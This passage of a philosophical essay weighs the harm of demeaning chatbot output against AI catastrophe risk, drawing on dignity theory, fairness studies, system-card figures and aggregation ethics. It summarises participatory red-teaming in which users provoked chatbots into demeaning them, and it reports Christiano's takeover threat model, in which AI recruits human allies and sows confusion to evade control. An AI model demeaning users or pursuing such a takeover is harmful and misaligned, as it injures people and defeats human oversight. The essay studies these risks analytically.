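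Bystanders can also affect a speaker's authority. Langton discusses the philosopher Ishani Maitra's example of a man who racially abuses an Arab woman on a subway and gains some authority from the other passengers' silence. On X, other users can likewise object to an insult or let it stand. In a private chat, only the user can object. The chatbot may well apologize, but nobody else sees the correction, and the next user may get the same insult.

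Companies are responsible for many such conversations. If a chatbot held a billion private conversations a week and demeaned someone in one of every million (both numbers are invented), there would be 1,000 demeaning conversations a week, each with a single witness. Whether together they amount to something public depends on what "public" means.

If demeaning people means affecting society as a whole, chatbots could do it. Monti mainly worries that chatbots supply the words people use to evaluate their lives and each other, so whoever controls the systems could gradually shape the values of a whole community of speakers. This could happen through private conversations alone. A model that slightly favors one way of describing immigrants could spread it widely even if no user ever saw another's screen. A mild bias across a billion conversations would probably matter more here than 1,000 insults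 scattered among them.

If "public" means that people know what others have seen, private conversations usually aren't public. Langton notes that speakers can make a practice seem normal by taking it for granted, as if everybody knows that everybody does it. A manager who privately reads a slander about Roma applicants doesn't learn that other managers have read it, and Roma people don't learn of it at all. Roma people may therefore keep their assurance even as their chances of an interview get worse.

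That changes if it becomes publicly known that the chatbot says the same thing to everyone. Roma applicants would then have reason to wonder, before every interview, what the manager had read. A chatbot is like a textbook in this respect, since children read a textbook alone but the whole country knows that schools use it. Journalists who expose a pattern of private insults therefore help to make it public, even as they contradict the insults.

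Waldron's argument therefore applies directly to Grok's posts on X and only partly to private chats. The case against demeaning someone in private must rest more on the wrong done to that person or on what readers go on to believe and do.

### Treating a chatbot as an equal

van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, locate the threat to dignity somewhere else entirely, in how people treat chatbots. They understand dignity as the standing that moral agents have as members of a moral community, who can make demands on each other and owe each other reasons. If a man is standing on your foot, you needn't appeal to his sympathy. You can demand that he move, and in doing so you treat him as someone who can understand a demand and act on it.

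On the usual view, an entity outside this community lacks the standing to offend anyone's dignity. Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that people can still offend their own dignity by treating such an entity as an equal. Their example is Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. Senators who had to consult the horse and heed its opinions would be humiliated, because they would be granting it authority over them when it could never recognize theirs. They think people are more easily drawn into this mistake with chatbots, because a chatbot can seem to respond with respect.

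By this standard, asking a chatbot for the weather forecast is harmless, but asking it which sources on the Middle East are reliable is a problem, because that assumes a judgment that chatbots lack. Asking for advice about family conflicts is worse, and using a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner is the most serious, even if it relieves loneliness.

Some of this seems too strict. People can rely on a chatbot's assessment of news sources because it is often useful, as they do with a restaurant rating, without granting it any authority over them. The reciprocity requirement is also doubtful. Parents speak respectfully to babies who cannot respect them in return, and nobody thinks the parents debase themselves. And if dignity belongs only to moral agents, it is unclear how the theory protects patients with advanced dementia.

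The theory supports part of the no-speaker objection. If chatbots are not moral agents, Grok itself cannot have offended anyone's dignity, and a person who demands a sincere apology from it mistakes it for one. But this does not excuse the people who build and deploy chatbots, because they are members of the moral community and can deny others their standing.

In customer service, they might do so without a slur. Someone who complains wants the problem fixed, but also wants someone to sincerely acknowledge the wrong. A chatbot can issue the refund and apologize, but on this view it cannot mean the apology. So if the insulted tenant writes to the housing authority and the same chatbot replies that it is very sorry, the authority has still not acknowledged what happened to her.

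## What exposure to demeaning and stereotyped output does to people

Experiments can show how often chatbots demean or stereotype people and how the output affects those who read it. They can't settle the moral question of whether a chatbot wrongs someone who never notices its insult. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, so on that view the findings would largely settle whether the output is wrong. They matter less on Hellman's account, though they are relevant to how capable a chatbot is of lowering anyone's standing. According to the dignity argument's first premise, people could learn of these findings and still object.

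Demeaning output could distress the people it demeans, change what other readers believe about them, or lead someone to deny them a job or a loan. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. How much each effect matters depends partly on how often people see such output.

### Counting stereotypes by swapping names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's models answer people differently depending on their first names. ChatGPT can learn a user's name from earlier conversations or from a profile the user writes, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats.

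The OpenAI researchers had a model answer the first message of a real conversation twice, once as if the user had a name common among women, such as Melissa, and once as if the user had a name common among men, such as Anthony. A second language model, GPT-4o, then compared the two answers without being shown which name went with which. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. The researchers hid the names because when they included them, GPT-4o called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the names.

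Chatbots also vary their answers at random, which can look like bias. Someone who asks for "ECE" projects, for example, may get ideas about education or engineering. If ChatGPT gave each kind half the time, whoever asked, a quarter of the pairs would look stereotyped, with education for Melissa and engineering for Anthony. Another quarter would show the reverse. The researchers subtracted the reverse share from the stereotyped share, so the net rate here would be zero. If Melissa got education 70% of the time and Anthony 30%, the stereotype would appear in 49% of pairs and its reverse in 9%, for a net rate of 40%.

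The real rates were far lower than in this invented example. Across a random sample of English-language requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1%, or less than one pair in 1,000. Open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, had the highest rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, had a rate above 2% on stories, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

GPT-4o also rated the answers of one widely used model, GPT-4o mini, on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy and politeness. The ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. This is some evidence against unequal courtesy, such as giving Thomas a friendly greeting but not Mohammed, although the researchers did not test for differences by religion.

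The rates are low in large part because of training. For four models, Eloundou and colleagues also tested a version from before reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that steers a model toward preferred answers. The finished models were roughly 3 to 12 times less biased. When "Melissa" typed "44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave an answer about the ratio of adults to infants. When "Anthony" typed it, the answer was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished version gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

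ChatGPT could stereotype people often and still have a net rate near zero, because the method detects only differences between users. If it made every nurse a woman in everyone's stories, Melissa and Anthony would get the same stories and the net rate would be zero. Swapping names also misses what people reveal about themselves by how they write. Eloundou and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or less education.

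GPT-4o's ratings of stereotypes also matched human ratings more closely for gender (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for comparisons of Black and white names (0.67) or Hispanic and white names (0.34). The findings on race are therefore less reliable than those on gender.

### Ordinary use and provoked use

OpenAI still runs a version of this test, using more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown high bias. It describes these prompts as about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in typical use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives GPT-5.5 a score of about 1.1%. That is more than ten times the 2024 ceiling for random requests, but it doesn't show that the models got worse, because the prompts are different, users now state their names at the start of the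 chat, and dividing by ten is a crude correction.

OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.5 would produce harassment in ordinary use by taking recent conversations with an earlier model, having GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and labeling the results automatically. About 0.056% of replies, or one in 1,800, potentially broke the company's rules on harassment. The same method gave about one in 2,100 for the previous model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). These figures don't account for the filters applied on top of the model, so users should see fewer violations. OpenAI also warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly off.

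The company runs a second set of tests on conversations it picked because its existing models handled them badly. The table gives the share of replies that broke the rules in these hard cases and the scores from the name test.

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, hard cases | 29.4% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| Hate, hard cases | 19.2% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
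| Gender stereotypes, name test | 1.28% | 1.00% | 0.88% | 1.12% |

For GPT-5.5, harassment was roughly 300 times as common in the hard cases as in ordinary use. Progress was also uneven. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's worse result on hate to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. But OpenAI also reports that a companion model, GPT-5.5 Instant, failed 17.3% of the hard cases on hate, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Instant. The company says its later GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol.

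Ordinary people can provoke demeaning output without much practice. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea to spend 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to demean people like them. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

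Users can elicit harmful output from a chatbot even when they aren't testing it. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examines conversations with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. In all four categories of harmful content, users usually turned harmful first, and the chatbots matched or overtook them only in later turns. These categories included violent and sexual content, so the finding is about harmful talk in general rather than contempt for a group.

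Someone who believes that ChatGPT regularly insults people who ask it for help is therefore probably mistaken. The belief may still be true of other chatbots. OpenAI's figures cover only its own models, and Grok went from ordinary replies to praising Hitler after a change of instructions. The harassment figures also don't show who was demeaned. A reply that helps a teenager write a cruel message to a classmate could presumably count as a violation, just as an insult to the teenager would.

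### What these counts leave out

Researchers have to decide which stereotypes are harmful before they can count them. In *StereoTales* (2026), crowd workers judged how harmful associations found in AI-written stories were. Their instructions gave three examples. Older characters were more often retired, which is generally benign. Characters with little education were more often conservative, which could reinforce a harmful stereotype. Muslim characters were more often literate than others, which generalizes about a religion but is arguably flattering.

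Some tests include items that are hard to connect with any harm. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) repeats a complaint by Blodgett and colleagues about a test item in which an exchange student's taste for Norwegian salmon might affect their choice of extracurricular activities. Other measures count the words that distinguish descriptions of Black women from those of white women, or score the emotional tone of a text. These measures can detect real stereotypes, but they can also pick up harmless differences.

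The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people rated the same conversation as more harmful when it stereotyped their own group. Eloundou and colleagues found no such split over gender, as men's and women's ratings both closely matched GPT-4o's. If members of a group notice more, a count based on the average rater will leave out some of what they object to.

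Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object to the usual definitions of representational harm. They surveyed the literature and found that nearly all the definitions were "behaviorist", meaning they refer to something observable, such as derogatory language or discrimination, and leave out what people think and feel. The one exception was the harm of denying people the right to identify themselves.

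They think this obscures the most important step. A chatbot that repeats a stereotype can increase discrimination only if someone reads the stereotype and comes to believe it or acts on it. Many readers reject what they read, because they think critically or know better from experience. A biased output may also reflect an existing inequality without adding to it. And some unflattering associations may be acceptable. For example, a model that links low education with poor credit could help officials design better policies, and removing the link could leave people with loans they cannot manage.

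Chien and Danks propose defining representational harm by changes in people's thoughts and emotions that could lead to harm. Suppose a bank's system labels a man a credit risk but gives him the loan anyway. He has lost nothing material, but he may come to think less of himself. Chien and Danks suggest detecting such changes with questionnaires that psychologists have validated. A distress scale could show whether stereotypes put people under stress, and a social anxiety scale could show whether people avoid situations in which they might confirm a stereotype. Researchers could also ask whether people now consider fewer careers or friendships.

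A questionnaire after every chat would annoy users, and those who answered might not be representative. Chien and Danks therefore expect that companies will often have to infer these changes from users' behavior, such as a drop in applications for some kind of job. In practice, this means using many of the behavioral measures they criticize, but as evidence of a harm rather than as the harm itself.

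Chien and Danks's definition is a good guide for experiments, but it doesn't cover everything in the dignity argument. The man who laughs when a chatbot says his countrymen never learn grammar might show no change on any of these scales. He would then have suffered no representational harm by their definition, but the remark would still demean him on Hellman's account.

### Effects on the people demeaned

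Kim and colleagues used several such questionnaires in their study of South Korean students and graduates. All 20 participants had attended universities outside Seoul, which many South Koreans look down on. The derogatory word for these universities is *jibangdae*, and their graduates face prejudice in hiring, dating and marriage. Participants filled in the questionnaires just before and just after trying to make a chatbot express this prejudice.

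The participants' distress rose sharply, with an effect size of 1.08, meaning the average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Negative emotions rose by almost as much. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. None reported lasting distress, and those who were happier with their university tended to become less distressed.

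Participants' opinions of themselves changed much less than their sense of how others saw their group. Neither their self-esteem nor their own regard for the group changed significantly. But they became more conscious of stigma (an effect size of 0.71), measured by asking whether they agreed, for example, that most graduates of Seoul universities don't see them as equals. They also thought others valued their group less (0.49).

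This pattern fits the distinction between self-esteem and standing well. The questions about stigma come close to measuring the assurance of equal treatment that Waldron wants to protect. Participants seem to have lost some of that assurance after private conversations, even though they learned nothing new from these about what other people had read.

The study can't show that the chatbots' words caused the change, because it had no comparison group. Participants spent 45 minutes on a tiring task that required them to think hard about prejudice against them, and many drew on humiliations from their own lives to write their prompts. That alone could have upset them and made them more conscious of stigma. Participants who found the task more frustrating also had a larger rise in negative emotions. A better study would include a second group doing the same task with a chatbot that always refused.

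Some of the smaller findings are also fragile. Overall regard for the group, which combines how members and others value it, fell by a margin that chance alone would produce about one time in 20. The researchers tested ten outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would reach that margin by chance. Self-esteem fell slightly, with an effect size that works out at about 0.27. That drop may be real even though the study couldn't confirm it, because a study of 20 people would usually miss an effect that small.

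The participants also differed from typical users. The researchers had asked applicants to describe bad experiences with this prejudice, and all but two of the 20 participants said it made them uncomfortable to some degree, so they may have been more sensitive than others in their group. But the researchers also turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, who might have reacted worse. All the participants knew the abuse was coming and had requested it, whereas someone who asks for help with a cover letter and gets an insult has no warning. Of the 20, 14 wanted more time, and many enjoyed being able to protect others like them, a reward that an ordinary user insulted by chance doesn't get.

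The results therefore apply most directly to people who test chatbots for a living. One reason to hire testers from the groups that chatbots demean is that they notice more, but the work is likely to harm them.

The evidence for other effects on the people demeaned comes from outside AI. Research on stereotype threat found that women did worse on mathematics tests after being reminded of the stereotype that women are bad at mathematics. Later attempts to reproduce this effect in large samples have had mixed results. Even where the effect is real, the reminder came just before a test, so these studies are weak evidence of how a stereotype in a chatbot's story affects someone who isn't about to take one.

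### Effects on what readers believe

A stereotype can also affect people outside the group it describes. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people made more stereotyped judgments after using biased AI systems. They give no effect sizes, and the experiments were not necessarily about chatbots. They also argue that chatbots are especially likely to have this effect because they sound authoritative and their biased answers can look neutral or even kind. This is plausible, but the way chatbots sound is not evidence that they have changed users' judgments.

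Beliefs about groups are hard to measure because people may hide their prejudices or not know they have them. Researchers therefore often use the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly someone associates two ideas, such as women and science, without asking directly (*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, 2025). In one experiment using the test, people who had just imagined a strong woman showed less gender bias than those who had imagined a weak woman, a vacation in the Caribbean, or nothing in particular.

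This suggests that even a brief mental image can shift people's associations, and a chatbot's story can supply such images. But the experiment is better evidence that counterexamples reduce bias than that stereotypes increase it. To show that stereotypes increase bias, the people who imagined a weak woman would have to show more bias than those who imagined the vacation. Association tests also measure something short of belief, since a person can link women with weakness more readily for a few minutes without concluding that women are weak.

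How much a chatbot's stereotypes influence people also depends on how often they have already encountered those stereotypes. An adult who has heard for decades that nurses are women may not be influenced much by one more story about a female nurse, but a child who gets most bedtime stories from a chatbot might be, and so might anyone reading about a group they know nothing about. An experiment that averages over all users could miss the effects on these readers.

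### Effects on decisions

People make decisions based on stereotypes. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent thousands of fictitious job applications to American employers. Applicants with names such as Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than applicants with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. The study shows how much prejudice can harm the people it targets, but not that reading a chatbot's output makes an employer more prejudiced.

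Other research tests the decisions that models make themselves. Eloundou and colleagues review several of these studies, which have conflicting results. Haim and colleagues found systematic discrimination against women and minorities. Nghiem and colleagues found that salary recommendations varied by up to 5% between groups. Tamkin and colleagues found an advantage for women, whose odds of a favorable decision were about a third higher. Morehouse and colleagues found that GPT-4 had learned stereotypes about gender and occupations, but that these did not strongly affect its evaluations of cover letters.

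A model's portrayals are a poor guide to its decisions. A model can write stories in which women rarely lead and still favor women when asked to choose between them and men. This weakens the argument that demeaning portrayals matter because they predict lost jobs and loans, but not the argument that they are bad in themselves.

Studies of models making decisions alone also leave out the human reader. In a randomized study by Goh and colleagues, which Eloundou and colleagues summarize, clinicians assessed written descriptions of patients with help from ChatGPT. The chatbot neither introduced nor worsened racial or gender bias in their decisions. This is good news about one ordinary use of ChatGPT, especially since other researchers found that GPT-4 relied on stereotypes when it wrote patient descriptions itself. But clinicians can rely on their training, and the study did not test what happens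 when a chatbot produces slander unprompted.

Researchers could easily design a direct test of how reading the slander that Roma applicants tend to steal affects a manager's decisions. They could give managers the same applications to assess, show half the managers chatbot advice containing the slander, and compare how many Roma applicants each group invited to an interview.

Such a study would need to be large, however. Suppose the slander cut the interview rate for Roma applicants from 20% to 18%. That would be a serious loss for a group that applies for many thousands of jobs, but researchers would need about 12,000 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller study could easily find no effect even though hundreds of people were losing interviews.

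## The reply that these harms are small and recoverable

People who put catastrophe first can hold that view whatever the results of the experiments. They can accept that a chatbot's slander upsets some readers and keeps some applicants from getting an interview, and still think these harms are too small to compare with the worst that AI could do. They make four claims in reply.

1. Each demeaning output does little harm to anyone.
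2. The people it harms recover, and so does society.
3. A catastrophe could kill millions of people or end humanity's chance to correct its mistakes.
4. So even a small probability of catastrophe outweighs all the demeaning output that chatbots produce.

Someone could accept the first three claims and reject the fourth, which also depends on whether small harms add up and how much very small probabilities should count.

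### Why catastrophe might dominate

The most ambitious version of this reply comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth's intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could have descendants for another billion years.

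Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10 million billion future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. By this measure, the harm done by a million slurs is very small. xAI also saw what went wrong with Grok and fixed it. Bostrom notes that people usually make things safer this way, but that an existential catastrophe leaves no opportunity to learn from failure.

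Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

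Christiano also explained why people might not regain control. He thinks an AI system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). His 10% estimate is one researcher's judgment, and forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures for a stricter definition of catastrophe. But even a much lower figure would be alarming.

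Bostrom writes that the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. By that standard, war and cancer are small problems too, so the argument gives no special reason to neglect insults. Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and says there are clearly other moral ends. Christiano's estimate doesn't depend on a billion-year future. If there is a 10% chance of a takeover that kills one person in a hundred, the expected loss is eight million lives.

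Even people who care most about the distant future disagree about how far preventing extinction should take priority over other goals. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that Bostrom's rule assumes the future will be either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. If many futures lie in between, it also matters which values and institutions become permanent. A defender of the dignity argument could add that AI systems might help make a ranking of peoples permanent. That is speculative, and it's a better reason to worry about subtle biases in systems governments rely on than about slurs on X.

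### Whether insults add up

A million insults can outweigh a death only if we can add up harms to different people, a practice called aggregation.

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends adding up harms across people, even when the conclusion seems terrible. He imagines a vast number of people whose mild headaches will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross thinks the rightness of an act depends on its results, and he argues that for some finite number of headaches the killing would be permissible. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, he reasons, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The chain continues up to some mutilation that, if enough people suffered it, would be worse than one death. If "worse than" carries over from each link to the next, enough headaches are worse than a death.

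Norcross adds that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one. If he is right, enough insults could outweigh a death even if each is slight, though his argument doesn't establish how many it would take.

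The philosopher T. M. Scanlon resists this kind of adding. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes his example of a man, Jones, who is getting extremely painful shocks after equipment fell on him in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks people should rescue Jones at once, however many viewers are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that only the objections of single individuals count, and no single viewer loses more than part of a match.

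Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, doubted that most people would agree about Jones. Many philosophers who judge rules by their total results would also rescue him, according to the encyclopedia, so the example alone doesn't refute aggregation. Applied to chatbots, Scanlon's approach would compare one person's complaint about being insulted with one person's complaint about being killed. The complaint about being killed would be stronger, no matter how many other people were insulted.

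Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a middle position in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and defended it in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*. He thinks that saving enough people from paraplegia can take priority over saving one life, but that sparing any number of people a mild headache never can. On his view, a claim counts against a stranger's life only if the person who has it would be permitted to choose it over saving that life. For example, a woman may use her own resources to save herself from paraplegia even if they could have saved a stranger's life, but she may not do the same to avoid a headache.

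In an online survey of 532 people, 64% gave Voorhoeve's pair of answers. Another 31% would save the life both times, and 4% thought enough cases of either ailment could outweigh saving the life. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

One insult from a chatbot doesn't count against a death under Voorhoeve's test, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid being told that people from their country never learn grammar. More serious consequences of demeaning output might count, such as a lost career or severe depression after months of abuse. On this view, we should count the people who suffer harms that serious rather than the number of insults.

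The middle position has a logical problem, as another of Norcross's examples shows. The driver of a runaway trolley must choose whether it kills one person, breaks a million people's legs, or gives ten billion people mild headaches. Suppose one death is less bad than the broken legs, and the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, but no number of headaches is as bad as a death. The rankings then form a circle, so whatever the driver chooses, another choice would have been better. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's view leads to such circles and that Voorhoeve hasn't solved the problem. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends this kind of view against related charges of inconsistency. A company could face this problem if it had to choose among work on slurs, fraud and deadly misuse, but not if it were choosing only between slurs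 and deaths.

An insult may also be worse than a headache that feels just as bad. The encyclopedia gives an argument from contractualism (the family of theories that includes Scanlon's) that torture is much worse than similar injuries from a lightning strike, because torture is an affront to human dignity. Voorhoeve limits his argument to harms with natural causes, so it doesn't address this difference. But people also commit catastrophic misuse, so the victims of an engineered epidemic would suffer an affront to their dignity as well as losing their lives.

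### Tiny risks add up in the same way

People who refuse to add up insults have trouble explaining why a very small probability of catastrophe should matter. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would reduce the risk of a deadly catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million. That saves 50 lives in expectation, so anyone who simply adds up the benefits will choose the research. But it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment would almost certainly save each patient's life. Curran concludes that people who are skeptical of aggregation should doubt that such research is obligatory, and even that it is permissible.

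The ten patients could instead be ten people whom a chatbot is about to insult. One premise of *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) is that a one-in-a-million risk of dying is better for a person than a moderate headache that lasts a day. If being insulted is as bad as such a headache, each of the ten has a stronger claim than any of the 100 million. A theory that compares people only one at a time would then favor preventing ten insults over saving 50 lives in expectation, which almost everyone would reject.

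Extending Voorhoeve's position to risks could avoid this result. An insult and a one-in-two-million chance of death are close enough in size that we could weigh them against each other, and 100 million such chances easily outweigh ten insults. But we would then have to add up the insults too, and enough of them would outweigh the 100 million chances of death.

People who put catastrophe first can accept this and rely on the totals, as Norcross would. They will find it harder to add up tiny risks of death while insisting that insults never add up. Francis looks for a theory that would allow something close to that combination. He argues that people who accept partial aggregation should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people, even if a few others will then certainly suffer the same harm. His argument is about serious harms on both sides, but it suggests that someone can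 take improbable catastrophes seriously without adding up minor harms such as headaches.

The difficulty also shrinks as the risk grows. If Christiano is right, each person's chance of dying in a takeover may be several percent, and everyone has a strong complaint without adding complaints across people. But one engineer's extra month of work would still change that chance very little.

### Many slights in one life

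Even someone who refuses to add up harms to different people can add up harms to the same person. Scanlon judges a principle by how it affects individuals, and a person can have a much stronger complaint about a lifetime of small insults than about any one of them. A woman may soon forget one remark about her accent. But if she hears such remarks week after week, at the bank, at work and from the housing authority's chatbot, she may stop applying for things or speaking up.

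It is hard to say how much of this complaint a chatbot's developer should answer for. The chatbot made perhaps one remark in a thousand, so the developer's share of the harm is small, like one driver's share of a city's smog. But knowingly adding to a burden that others created can also be wrong, and then the earlier remarks make the next one worse. A developer who knows which groups already hear the most contempt therefore has a reason to take special care with output about them.

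The harm from repeated insults accumulates, so a remark can matter more to its target than to an onlooker who sees it once. But this doesn't make every slur serious, because someone who rarely hears insults has no accumulated harm for a chatbot to add to.

### What it means to recover

A harm is recoverable if the victim, or society, can return to roughly the earlier condition. The claim that these harms are recoverable is most convincing about individuals, though it fails when someone dies. Most people get over a single insult, and none of the South Korean students and graduates who provoked chatbots into demeaning them reported lasting distress.

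Recovery takes time, however, so frequent insults can prevent it even when a person could recover from any one of them. A man who needs a week to get over an insult is back to normal most of the time if he hears one every two months, but never if he hears one every three days. Some losses are also permanent even when the distress passes. An applicant who misses an interview because of a chatbot's slander may feel fine within days and still never get that job.

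A group's recovery depends on other people. Jews cannot restore their own standing if their neighbors believe the stereotypes that Grok repeated. Deleting Grok's posts probably returned things to roughly how they were before, but those stereotypes were already circulating then, so this is a poor kind of recovery for a group that people already look down on.

For civilization as a whole, slurs are far less harmful than the worst catastrophes. No plausible number of slurs would stop people from noticing a fault and fixing it. By contrast, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

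But society's ability to recover from a harm is no evidence that the harm is slight. Bostrom points out that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show up on a graph of the world's population over the last century. He uses the graph to explain how much worse extinction would be, but it also shows that civilization can recover from terrible things. Civilization would recover from an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people, too. That attack would be much worse than a million insults mainly because of what it would do to the victims, not because of its effect on humanity's future.

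### What repair requires, and whether a chatbot can apologize

A person can recover from a wrong without the wrongdoer making amends for it. If a neighbor smashes your window and your insurer replaces it, the neighbor still owes you an apology.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), describe apology as a technology for repairing relationships. A person who apologizes acknowledges a wrong and renounces it, and so shows respect for the victim's dignity and moral standing. This makes apology an especially fitting response to demeaning treatment. The paper uses the philosopher Nick Smith's account of an ideal apology, which has twelve features. Among other things, the person apologizing must be responsible for the wrong, accept the blame, feel sorrow or guilt, promise to reform and make amends, and convey the apology to the victim.

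Chatbots readily produce the words of an apology. When a user asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon and then asked why it had assumed the surgeon was a man, it replied that this was "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologized for perpetuating a stereotype. Magnus and colleagues think this is at most a rote apology, like the recording a bank plays to customers on hold. In their view, a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions and feels no remorse. It also tends to apologize whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is baseless.

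One of Magnus and colleagues' supporting reasons is getting weaker. They noted that many chatbots kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't sustain a relationship, but chatbots with memory can now carry information forward. A developer could also build a chatbot that reliably avoids repeating a mistake it has apologized for. They accept that such a chatbot would come closer to Smith's ideal, though it still wouldn't feel remorse.

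Users seem to like chatbot apologies that include an explanation and express empathy, according to research that Magnus and colleagues cite. So an apology from the housing authority's chatbot might relieve a tenant's hurt feelings. But it might also make repair less likely if she thinks the authority itself has acknowledged the wrong.

A company can apologize properly, or at least its managers can. xAI publicly apologized for Grok's posts, deleted the instructions it blamed for them and tested the repair. That response had several of Smith's features, and the apology could reach many of the people who had seen the posts. Harm from private output is harder to repair. If a chatbot tells a manager that Roma applicants tend to steal, the harm is recoverable in principle, but nobody will repair it in practice. The applicants never find out, and the developer may not either. To make amends, the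 developer would have to find the conversation, correct the claim with the manager and trace the people who lost interviews. This would require reading private conversations, which many users would object to.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people and chatbots have a trillion exchanges a year and one in a million is demeaning, which makes a million demeaning replies a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an AI catastrophe that kills a million people, or 10,000 expected deaths. There are then 100 demeaning replies for every expected death, so the catastrophe is the bigger problem unless a demeaning reply is at least a hundredth as bad as a death, which hardly anyone believes.

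Suppose a company has money for one more project. A project on offensive output would prevent 500,000 cases a year. A project on catastrophe would lower the yearly probability by one in a million, from 1% to 0.9999%, which saves one life in expectation. If saving a life is worth $10 million, the project on offensive output is better if preventing a case is worth more than $20.

Someone who values the harm of an insult at $100 would therefore consider the catastrophe a thousand times as big a problem as insults ($100 billion a year against $100 million), but would still fund the project on insults because that project would do five times as much good. The size of a problem doesn't show how much the next project would reduce it. This result depends on the assumptions used.

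| Assumption changed | Expected lives saved by the catastrophe project | Value per case at which the projects are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $20 |
| The catastrophe project lowers the probability by only one in 100 million | 0.01 | $0.20 |
| The easy fixes are done, so the other project prevents only 5,000 cases | 1 | $2,000 |
| The yearly chance is 10%, and the project removes the same share of it | 10 | $200 |
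| The catastrophe kills a billion people | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| The catastrophe ends humanity, at the cost of Bostrom's 10 million billion future lives | 10 billion | $200 billion |

If an insult is valued at $100, the project on insults does more good in the first two rows and less in the other four. In the second and third rows, both problems are as big as before, and only the effect of the next project has changed. In the last row, Bostrom's argument dominates because so many lives are at stake that the catastrophe project would do more good even if it lowered the probability by only one in a trillion.

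OpenAI's estimate of the share of replies that potentially break its harassment rules is hundreds of times higher than one in a million, though many of those replies may demean nobody. A higher rate of demeaning output makes the problem bigger, but it changes the choice only if the next project would also prevent more cases.

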